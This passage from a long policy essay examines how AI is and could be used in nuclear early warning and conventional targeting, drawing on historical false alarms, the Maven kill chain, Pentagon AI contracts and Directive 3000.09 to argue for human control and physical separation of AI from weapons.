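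A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the next alarms, in 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start the engines of their aircraft, while his staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way, and soon the Pentagon's display showed an attack too. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

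Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data was false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had reported nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. The officers could check the sensors because data from the satellites and the main radars for submarine-launched missiles reached each command post directly, as well as through NORAD's computers. The water utility's operator has no such independent source when all her figures come from one faulty meter.

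The same component had caused a six-second false warning on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to the President. After 3 June, engineers changed the computer program to recognise the error. On 6 June, NORAD was running its equipment in the same configuration to find the cause when the fault recurred. The new program did not immediately identify it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

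### What NORAD changed

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, says that the Air Force responded to the 1979 alarm with a $16 million test facility away from the command post. The facility duplicated the functions of the live computers so that engineers could develop and test software without using them. Hart and Goldwater describe it as "electrically and physically separated" from the command post, which makes it a clear example of officials adopting physical separation because of an accident.

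The 1980 alarms led to other changes. NORAD had been testing its lines with blank attack warnings, which differed from real ones by a single digit, so one bad chip could turn a test into a warning. It switched to a different kind of test message, following the same principle as the pulse pattern in a weapon, that a dangerous signal should be hard to produce by accident. NORAD also installed a display of its outgoing messages, because its officers had been unable to see what the other command posts were receiving. Software began checking that these messages matched the data that had gone in. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

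GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony to Congress from September 1985, reported that false alarms had continued despite these measures. In a 1980 memorandum quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown had warned President Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead from time to time, but said there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

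Brown was more confident than the evidence justified. People did recognize every alarm as false, but the errors of June 1980 were crude, and they occurred when no crisis made a Soviet attack seem likely. The officers seemed confused after they had identified the error, and Hart and Goldwater doubted whether they could have handled a real attack that arrived just after a burst of false data.

The 1979 accident is especially relevant to AI because engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack and would have to train and test a warning model largely on simulated ones. This would put more realistic false data near the warning network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a March 1980 test at a new radar site, not yet in service, where the system mistook a simulated target for a real one and NORAD convened a conference to evaluate it. A separate test facility is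 therefore at least as important for AI as it was for the software of 1979.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the shift at a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very tense. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then of four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would not consist of five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators blamed the error on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

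The evidence for the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is weak. Much of the story comes from his own later interviews and from a retired general's recollections in the 1990s. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, and he did not control any missiles. Other people would have evaluated a report of an attack. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations maintained that no decision to launch could have rested on a single source of data. That statement served Russia's interest in appearing safe, but it fits what historians know of Soviet procedures. It is reasonable to conclude that Petrov stopped a false warning early, and that nobody can say what would have happened if he had passed it on.

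Petrov's reasoning matters more here than the counterfactual. The satellite data indicated an attack, but he rejected that conclusion because of what he knew about strategy and about the system's immaturity. A model that received only the satellite data could not have used either argument.

### The people inside Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system, called Perimeter, to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. It came into service in the mid-1980s and is better known in the West as the Dead Hand. In the most widely accepted account, it worked in stages:

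1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decided to act, they launched special rockets that broadcast the launch order to missiles across the country.

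Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, insisted that the crew made the final decision. Other former officials gave conflicting accounts in interviews in the early 1990s. One described a command rocket that sensors could trigger automatically, and another said that designers had developed a fully automatic version but that the military leadership had rejected it. Russian commanders have since confirmed that the system exists but have not published its design. On balance, the evidence suggests that a human crew made the final decision, but most of it comes from the memories of people who worked on different parts of a secret programme.

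Even on Yarynich's account, the crew could refuse to launch, which no automatic trigger can do, but they could hardly check what had happened. Cut off from their leaders, they would have had little information beyond the readings from the system's own sensors.

### Where AI would go

Missile warning systems already use simple, rule-based AI to identify launches and pass the results to human operators for validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. A newer NORAD tool, Pathfinder, combines information from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors whose data used to stay in separate systems.

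Proposals for further uses fall into a few groups:

- In warning, AI would combine sensor data and filter out false signals such as space debris or reflected sunlight.
- In decision support, it would model how a crisis might escalate and suggest options that advisers had overlooked.
- In planning, it would help prepare strike plans and flight paths, and estimate which forces and communications had survived an attack.
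- In maintenance, it would predict which parts are about to fail.

Lin also lists personnel screening as a possible use of AI. The US military continuously evaluates the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, and AI could flag financial trouble or misconduct for a person to review. Lin has seen no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch.

The case for AI is strongest in warning. Sensors now produce more data than officers can combine unaided, and some new weapons manoeuvre in flight, which makes their targets harder to predict. A model that classified sunlight on clouds as harmless might have spared Petrov from having to decide whether the alarm was real. If better analysis resolved ambiguous signals sooner, leaders would have more time to confer, and more of them could take part. Keeping AI out also carries risks, because people make mistakes.

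Such a model is hard to test. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences that NORAD called in 1979 and the first half of 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. None of the threats turned out to be an attack. Engineers could use records like these to estimate how often a model raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real attack, because the records contain no real attacks.

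Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 simulation for a real attack, because a realistic simulation contains everything the sensors would report. That depends on where the AI got its data. If the data came from the computers that held the simulation, the AI would probably have made this mistake. If it came directly from the satellites and radars, there would have been no attack to report. Designers can let command posts check the AI's combined picture against the raw sensor reports by sending those reports over a path that the AI cannot alter. Replacing the separate reports with a single AI display would remove the comparison that exposed the faulty chip.

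### How many minutes AI could save

According to Hays, an intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and an attack by submarine or by some shorter-range weapons only minutes. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the United States wants to launch its own land-based missiles before it lands. The times below are illustrative, and some of the steps would overlap in practice.

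| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Radars come within range and confirm it | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Officers assess the data | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Officers convene a conference and brief the President | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The order reaches the crews and the missiles leave | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time left for the President to decide | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |

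The AI gives the President two more minutes, a useful but modest gain. It can't speed up radar confirmation, because the radars can't detect the missile until it rises above their horizon. Acting on the satellite data alone would save nine minutes but remove the radar check. A government might be tempted to skip that check if the AI expressed very high confidence.

Against a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, the steps other than radar confirmation take 13 minutes without AI and 11 with it, which would leave the President one minute. No realistic improvement in analysis would give the President time for a considered decision, so the time pressure has to be reduced in some other way. Lin points out that the pressure comes largely from missiles in silos, which an attacker might destroy on the ground. A country that relied on submarines and could safely wait would not need to act on a warning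 at all. Giving up silos has other military disadvantages, which Lin does not weigh, but his example shows that the benefit of faster analysis depends on what forces a country has.

Leaders would also have to use the saved time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". If a faster assessment only leads to a faster decision, the President gains nothing from the two minutes. For this reason, Hays recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

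### Which proposals require separation

Lin sets out five principles: humans should remain the most important element of command; governments should judge AI together with the forces it supports; they should not count on international limits that nobody can verify; they should restrain their own riskier uses; and they can use AI to strengthen human control. On restraint, he lists six conditions that make a use less risky: mistakes matter little, industry already does something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear right answer to compare it with, the rest of the system can operate without the AI, and an independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

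The fifth condition, which Lin calls separability, resembles what the Australian Signals Directorate means by isolation. Separability means that the system can keep running when the AI is disconnected, but it allows a connection in normal operation. The sixth condition resembles an independent safety system. Lin treats both as signs of lower risk rather than requirements.

Mishra and Reiner mainly describe the technology. They concentrate on AI tools for particular tasks and deliberately leave out hypothetical AI with general or superhuman abilities. They observe that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. This preference concerns the software, not its connections. An earlier study from the same institute (2023) considered how rivals could build confidence in each other's use of AI.

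The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* asks US defence and nuclear agencies to agree on a standard way to assess AI. They would test how often a model invents information, how people use it when they are tired or under pressure, and how well it withstands attack. The memo also recommends giving the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the US arsenal. In another Federation report, Hays calls for AI that outsiders can audit and interfaces that encourage reflection. He rates AI-directed strikes without human authorisation as high risk, automatic rerouting of messages as medium and predictive maintenance as low.

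| Proposal | Main safeguard | Separation of AI from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | Meaningful human control and self-restraint | Favours systems that can run without the AI |
| Mishra and Reiner | Human oversight of narrow tools | Not required |
| Federation of American Scientists | Standard tests before adoption | Not required |
| Hays | Resilience, audits and human-centred design | Not required, though he wants hard limits on autonomy |

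None of these proposals requires that the AI have no electronic path to the controls. Such a requirement may have seemed unnecessary because coded locks and two-person control already stand between a computer and a warhead. But those barriers protect only the end of the chain. The AI in Hays's medium-risk example, which reroutes messages around damaged links, could accidentally leave a senior commander out of a conference without sending anything to a weapon. Forbidding an AI to alter the path of a warning or an order would prevent this, but it would also sacrifice the faster recovery from jamming that the AI was supposed to provide.

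### What governments have promised

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a person "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this commitment beyond the launch decision and seems to cover the assessment of warnings. Cotton repeated the commitment in March 2025, after a change of administration. France and the United Kingdom joined the United States in a similar statement in July 2022.

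Lin finds the promise to keep a human in the loop too vague. Suppose that computers handled every step from sensor data to a confident recommendation, and the President saw the result only at the end. A human would be in the loop, but he would have only the computers' output to go on, and automation bias would make him less likely to question it. Lin prefers terms such as "meaningful human control" because they at least prompt people to ask what the human is supposed to do.

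In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was politically important because China had not joined the earlier statement. It is narrower than the US commitment because it covers only the decision itself, so an AI could assess the warning, draft the options and transmit the order without contradicting the affirmation.

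Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 addresses the equipment more directly. Its statement of policy is that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards in three areas: how weapons systems function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the President's decision. An AI that could generate valid launch codes would arguably breach this policy even if it never used them. But Congress wrote "should not" and attached no penalty, and a designer could argue that a well-protected connection does not compromise the safeguards.

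In a non-binding resolution adopted in late 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to keep nuclear command systems that use AI under human control and oversight. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

| Commitment | Part of the chain it covers | Bars an electronic connection? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Informing and executing the President's decision | No |
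| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, defence act for 2025 | Safeguards, validation of orders, execution | Not expressly, though some connections might breach it |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications | No |

All four concern what people must do or control, so a government could connect an AI to the launch equipment and still honour them, as long as a person had to approve the AI's output. To promise separation, a government would have to specify which equipment AI cannot be connected to, for example by excluding AI from any network that can generate or transmit a launch order.

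### Replacing old equipment

Some of the separation in today's system exists only because the equipment is old. Until 2019, a network that carried messages to US nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Hays notes that many parts of the system began as analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. An intruder on the internet cannot reach a machine that has no network connection, even if its designers left the connection out only because such networks did not yet exist. Modernisation can remove this protection without anyone deciding to. Engineers could guard against this by listing everything the old equipment could not do, such as accept a remote command, and deciding for each item whether the new equipment should also be unable to do it.

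Keeping the old machines is not a safe alternative. The computers behind the 1980 alarms had no internet connection either, but a chip in them still failed. GAO traced much of the system's trouble to a 1970 decision that made NORAD use standard military computers unsuited to its work. The upgrade ran five years late, postponed 49 requirements, and left the power supply unreliable. Old equipment also becomes harder to repair, and it lacks encryption and error checks that modern electronics can use.

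The older warning satellites passed a formal certification intended to show that they would work exactly as required under attack. Their successors will share the task with many cheaper satellites, some of them commercial, and not all of these have met that standard. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from the uncertified satellites, when a report from the certified ones might be enough to wake the President. An AI that merged both into one probability would make the question harder to answer, because the officer could no longer tell which sensors supported the warning, whereas labelling each source on the display would take little effort.

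### Checking a rival's separation

A government that separates its AI from its nuclear forces might want its rivals to do the same, and to prove it. Lin considers agreements to limit AI in nuclear command and control unverifiable. Governments can use satellites to count missile silos and submarines, but not to inspect software. An inspector inside a command post would have to know exactly what code was running, and a government determined to cheat could disguise it.

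Inspectors can't easily confirm that a nuclear command system has no hidden connection to an AI, although separation looks easier to verify than software because they can examine cables and data diodes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, the US system has more than 200 components. If one of 200 had a hidden link to an AI and inspectors examined 20 at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. For a 90 per cent chance they would have to examine 180, which would give them a nearly complete map of how to disable their host's nuclear forces.

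Arms control experts have faced a similar conflict over warheads. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international specialists worked on instruments that would let an inspector confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without learning the warhead's design. The instruments would measure the container and display only a yes or a no. Nobody has an equivalent for a command network. It would have to establish that something is absent from a system spread over thousands of kilometres, and the owner could add a cable the day after the inspection.

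More modest measures would reveal less. A government could publish the rule it follows, as the United States did when it described the principle of coded locks in the 1960s. It could also invite observers to an exercise in which a crew receives and authenticates an order with all its computer networks disconnected. This would show that the force can operate without AI, but not that it does so every day.

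Verification matters more for some dangers than for others. A country that refrains from using AI to locate submarines benefits its rivals, so they have little reason to trust an unverified promise. But a country has its own reason to keep AI separate from its nuclear chain of command, because it would be among the first to suffer from an accidental launch. The United States installed its strong links and coded locks without waiting for the Soviet Union to prove that it had done the same.

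## Conventional weapons and targeting

Conventional weapons have no equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear warheads, and armies want to hit a target before it moves. The US Army has therefore connected many systems that once relied on people to carry target data between them by hand. Soldiers call the whole sequence, from the first sensor reading to the shot, the kill chain.

### From a satellite image to a rocket launcher

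The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Maven gathers data from satellites and other sensors, uses computer vision to mark possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. A separate program, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), turns an approved target into a fire mission, an order for a particular gun or launcher to hit that target.

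The table follows a tank through this chain.

| Step | What happens | How the information moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite photographs the area | Automatically |
| Detection | A computer-vision model marks a shape as a possible tank | Automatically, to an analyst's screen |
| Identification | An analyst decides whether it is a tank and where it stands | The analyst confirms it on the screen |
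| Approval | Officers check that the target is lawful, rank it against others and choose a weapon | An officer approves the request on the screen |
| Fire control | AFATDS prepares the fire mission | By digital message to the launcher |
| Firing | The crew receives the mission | The crew fires |

The Kentucky National Guard, whose artillery brigade used Maven from a base in Jordan, says that once people have confirmed a target, its data can pass into AFATDS to generate a fire mission. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an exercise in which staff sent targets to the AFATDS of an artillery brigade in Nevada, and the brigade then fired live ammunition. The last link, to the launcher, is also digital. In May 2025, according to the U.S. Army, the planned successor to AFATDS sent a fire mission to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, whose crew went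 through the firing sequence without a rocket.

Nobody on this path has to retype the coordinates. As with the "approve" button that the water utility considered, the link sends the target onwards as soon as somebody clicks. Public accounts describe no hardware that would block the data without that click. The launcher's crew could still refuse to fire, but they have only the coordinates of a target that may be tens of kilometres away. They can therefore judge whether the order is genuine but not whether it is right, like a nuclear missile crew.

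People still copy data between systems that have no direct link. The U.S. Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven* reports that aviation staff at Al Asad Air Base in Iraq in 2025 transcribed planned flight routes onto the shared map by hand until specialists began developing a direct import into Maven. Soldiers near the front also still pass targeting information by voice. A soldier guiding an aircraft onto a target reads the location over the radio, and the pilot reads back the position, elevation and any restrictions before attacking.

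### What the links save

In an early Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite pictures, and the system passed the tank's position to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, said that passing the target took 743 minutes and that the same step later took less than one minute (Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*).

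Retyping a pair of coordinates takes far less than 12 hours, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, probably from getting incompatible systems to exchange data at all. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how much time a human relay adds. The earlier estimate for the water utility was under a minute to read, enter and confirm one setting.

Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. But an exercise is less demanding than a war, and Probasco, who left out operational details because the system is still in use, gives no measure of performance that outsiders could check. Cogbill himself graded Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* notes that the Pentagon has since made the system a programme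 of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally and nobody checked anyone else's work, each decision would get 72 seconds (3,600 × 20 / 1,000). At the 140 seconds assumed for one careful pump setting, the work would need 39 people. Fire-support systems may not keep up either. Engineers designed AFATDS in the 1980s to handle up to 120 requests for fire an hour at a brigade, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control*, although later versions may manage more.

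Approval takes longer than transmission. The Field Artillery Association counts as an achievement the corps's ability to review a sensitive target, which needs special permission, within two hours. After a two-hour review, removing a minute of typing makes almost no difference to when the rocket lands.

### Wrong coordinates

A typing error can send a weapon far from its target. Military maps give a position as metres east and north within a grid square, so typing 42817 instead of 48217 for the easting puts the target position off by 5.4 kilometres. A digital link prevents this kind of error, as would a check character like the one the water utility could add to its settings.

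Three well-documented disasters had other causes, though. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan measured the position of a Taliban post with a satellite navigation receiver and then changed its battery. When the receiver restarted, it displayed its own position. He passed those coordinates to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five Afghan allies. In 1999 American intelligence officers used an unsuitable method to try to locate a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade from its street address. They instead produced accurate coordinates for the Chinese embassy, where the bombs killed three people. Databases of protected buildings still listed the embassy at its old address.

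The third case is the October 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew of an American gunship received coordinates for a building that the Taliban held. The aircraft had moved away from its planned position to avoid a possible missile, and its sensors pointed at an empty field. The crew instead chose the hospital, a nearby building that seemed to fit the description. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the hospital on a list of protected sites but did not notice the match. The attack killed 42 people.

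An automatic transfer would have passed on all three wrong targets unchanged. Software could have stopped two of them by comparing the target with the controller's own position or with the protected list, and neither comparison needs an electronic path from an AI to a weapon. In Belgrade the protected list was wrong, so only someone who knew the city could have caught the mistake.

### On a server or on the weapon

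AI in a data centre and AI on a weapon run on different hardware and have different weaknesses. A large language model runs on racks of processors in a data centre, and a soldier uses it over a network, so she loses access if the network fails. The company that hosts the model can record requests, update the filters that block some of them, and withdraw the service.

A drone's on-board model is usually much smaller. It may only recognise vehicles in a camera image and keep one of them in the centre of the frame. It runs on a small computer behind the camera, an arrangement engineers call edge deployment. Because the model needs no network, neither a jammer nor the company that made it can interrupt it once the drone is in the air.

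In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to debates that treat "military AI" as a single thing. They separate systems that process intelligence or nominate targets from systems in the weapon, such as software that steers the last stretch after the operator loses contact, and argue that a criticism of one may not apply to the other. A person might reject a bad target nomination, but nobody can correct an on-board model that mistakes a tractor for a tank after contact is lost.

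### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Department of War

This distinction became a contract term in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. The company describes the arrangement as "cloud-only" and says that it runs the safety filters itself and that staff with security clearances stay involved. It will not put models on edge devices, where the department might use them for autonomous lethal weapons.

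The contract clauses that OpenAI published are narrower than the red line on weapons. They forbid using the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy does not require a person to approve every attack, so the clauses leave room for some autonomous weapons. OpenAI describes the cloud limit as part of the agreement, but it does not appear in the published clauses.

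OpenAI also says the contract keeps today's rules in force even if policy later changes. The published text supports this for testing, where it cites the January 2023 version of the department's directive, but the clause on human control gives no date.

The AI company Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. OpenAI said Anthropic had the same red lines on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but did not believe the contracts it had seen would uphold them. OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A US appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

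The government also changed its general policy through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says observers largely consider the memorandum a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

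A vendor that can switch off the model in a weapon system holds a kind of manual override from outside the chain of command. The government understandably objects, since a company could withdraw a tool in the middle of a battle. But OpenAI's assurances depend partly on that same ability, because filters protect its red lines less well if the company needs permission to tighten them.

### Does the location matter?

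OpenAI's control over access to its models supports its promise. A weapon that must finish an attack without a network needs a model on board, and OpenAI has not supplied one. Every request passes through equipment that the company controls, where its filters and staff may detect misuse. To break the rule, a military user would need a copy of the model, which a Pentagon administrator's password would not provide.

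The opposing case starts with the many weapons that need no AI on board. A guided rocket flies to whatever coordinates it receives. If a model in a data centre picked the target and the network passed the coordinates through fire control to a launcher, the model would have directed the attack without running on the rocket. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The filters may not help much here, because a request to rank 20 vehicles by military importance looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a program will forward it.

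The opposing argument is stronger on target selection, and OpenAI's is stronger on attacks after contact is lost. Cloud hosting keeps the model out of the weapon, but the model could still have a control channel to it. The water utility's AI could run a thousand kilometres away and still flood the hillside if its settings went straight to the pumps. To rule out remote direction of weapons, the contract would have to require a break between the model and fire control, such as a person who confirms each target on a separate system that the model cannot write to.

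### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public version dates from 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A homing missile can count as semi-autonomous even if it finds its target after launch, as long as the crew's procedures make it likely that the selected target is the only one in the missile's view.

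The directive requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that many people inside the Pentagon believed the original 2012 version did. A commander can arguably exercise the required judgement before launch, by choosing the area, time and type of target.

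The armed forces must verify hardware and software, test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes. They must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram any AI. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment, but the Deputy Secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems are exempt from it.

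If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department must be able to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways. However, the directive requires only "operator-supervised" weapons to let a person stop an attack in progress, and it also allows other kinds.

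The directive does not require hardware separation. Designers must provide appropriate system safety, cyber security and protection against tampering, but they do not have to keep an AI off the network that carries fire orders, install a one-way link or build the stop function as a separate circuit. A weapon whose AI, fire control and off switch all run on one computer could comply if it passed its tests. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how far it covers a target nomination system in a data centre.

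NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. The legal website Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Separately, a Senate committee has approved a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also make the department report incidents with autonomous weapons, but it does not specify what that judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

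A revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg News, describes current practice as people initiating actions and foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). That would replace the officer's approval with a chance to object. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

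Australia's partners use three different policy wordings, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education. Britain's, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. Britain has said that it does not intend to develop weapons that work without such involvement, which is a firmer commitment than the American one. Both policies describe what people must be able to do and let designers decide how to wire the hardware.

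### When jamming cuts the link

Armed forces have three main objections to keeping a person between the AI and the weapon. The first is that the person can lose contact with the weapon, and most of the evidence for this comes from the war in Ukraine. A pilot steers a small attack drone using video from its camera. Near the target, jammers drown out the radio signal, and hills or trees block it as the drone descends. A drone without its own guidance then usually misses.

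Both sides have responded with software that guides the drone through the last part of the attack. In the simpler version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear, and the on-board model follows it for the rest of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These are wartime estimates, not results from controlled trials, but even half that improvement would explain why armies want the software.

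In this version, the pilot still chooses the target but loses a small amount of control. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, she loses control for the last 20 seconds, when she might have seen a civilian car pull up or soldiers raise their hands.

Just Security says Russia's V2U drone can work without a radio link, and Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and choose its own targets. When it does, nobody may have looked at the particular vehicle before the drone attacks it, and an operator can refuse the attack only before take-off. Jamming is a good reason to use automatic guidance over the last few hundred metres, but a weaker reason to let the drone choose its target, because a pilot can often mark the target before the signal fails.

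A human pilot can also keep control of a drone despite jamming. Since 2024 both armies have flown large numbers of drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers can't affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and sometimes snags or breaks. Commanders can't use these drones to strike 100 kilometres away, but over ten kilometres the fibre overcomes jamming without any AI.

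### When a missile leaves seconds

A ship can have little time to defend itself against a low-flying missile, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. Suppose the crew aims to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the ship needs 5 seconds to establish the missile's track, and its interceptor takes 6 seconds to cover those 5 kilometres.

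| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 28 km to 5 km | 77 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Tracking and interceptor flight | 11 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time left to decide | 66 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time per missile if eight arrive together | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |

A person would have time to approve an interception of the single slow missile, but not to retype its position and also think about it. Against eight fast missiles, even pressing a button for each would take too long. The speeds and distances are illustrative, but no plausible change to them would give an officer several minutes.

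This objection succeeds, and US policy already reflects it. Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against attacks of this kind. The exemption applies only when the targets are equipment, such as missiles and drones, rather than people. This distinction is less clear in practice because equipment can have people inside. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two crewed aircraft.

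People can still rule out certain shots in advance when a weapon fires automatically. A captain chooses when to switch on automatic fire and in which direction. Engineers can add a limit that works like a safety trip in an industrial plant, such as allowing fire only at objects that fly below 50 metres, exceed 250 metres a second and head for the ship. No airliner meets those conditions in normal flight. A simple program on separate equipment can enforce the limit, so that a mistaken AI classification can't override it.

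### When the opponent automates

The remaining objection is that an enemy who removes people from the chain will act first. According to the April 2026 doctrine, the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require completely autonomous systems. US forces are organising for that possibility. C4ISRNET reports plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a new Army command under a 1 October memo, with autonomous systems due in the field by fiscal 2028.

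How much speed matters depends on the target. A self-propelled gun can fire and drive away within a couple of minutes, so an army that takes ten minutes to approve return fire will miss it. Matching an opponent's automation helps against a target like this, but it gains nothing against an enemy headquarters in a concrete bunker, which will still be there the next day.

Faster targeting can also help the enemy. In the Scarlet Dragon exercise, the algorithm correctly found an inflatable tank that served as a practice target. But an opponent can use inflatable tanks as decoys, and an automated force would fire missiles at them at a rate of hundreds an hour. Weather can also cause the software to make errors. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse as conditions changed and asked the developers to improve them. Without people monitoring the software, a force might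 have learned of the problem from missed shots.

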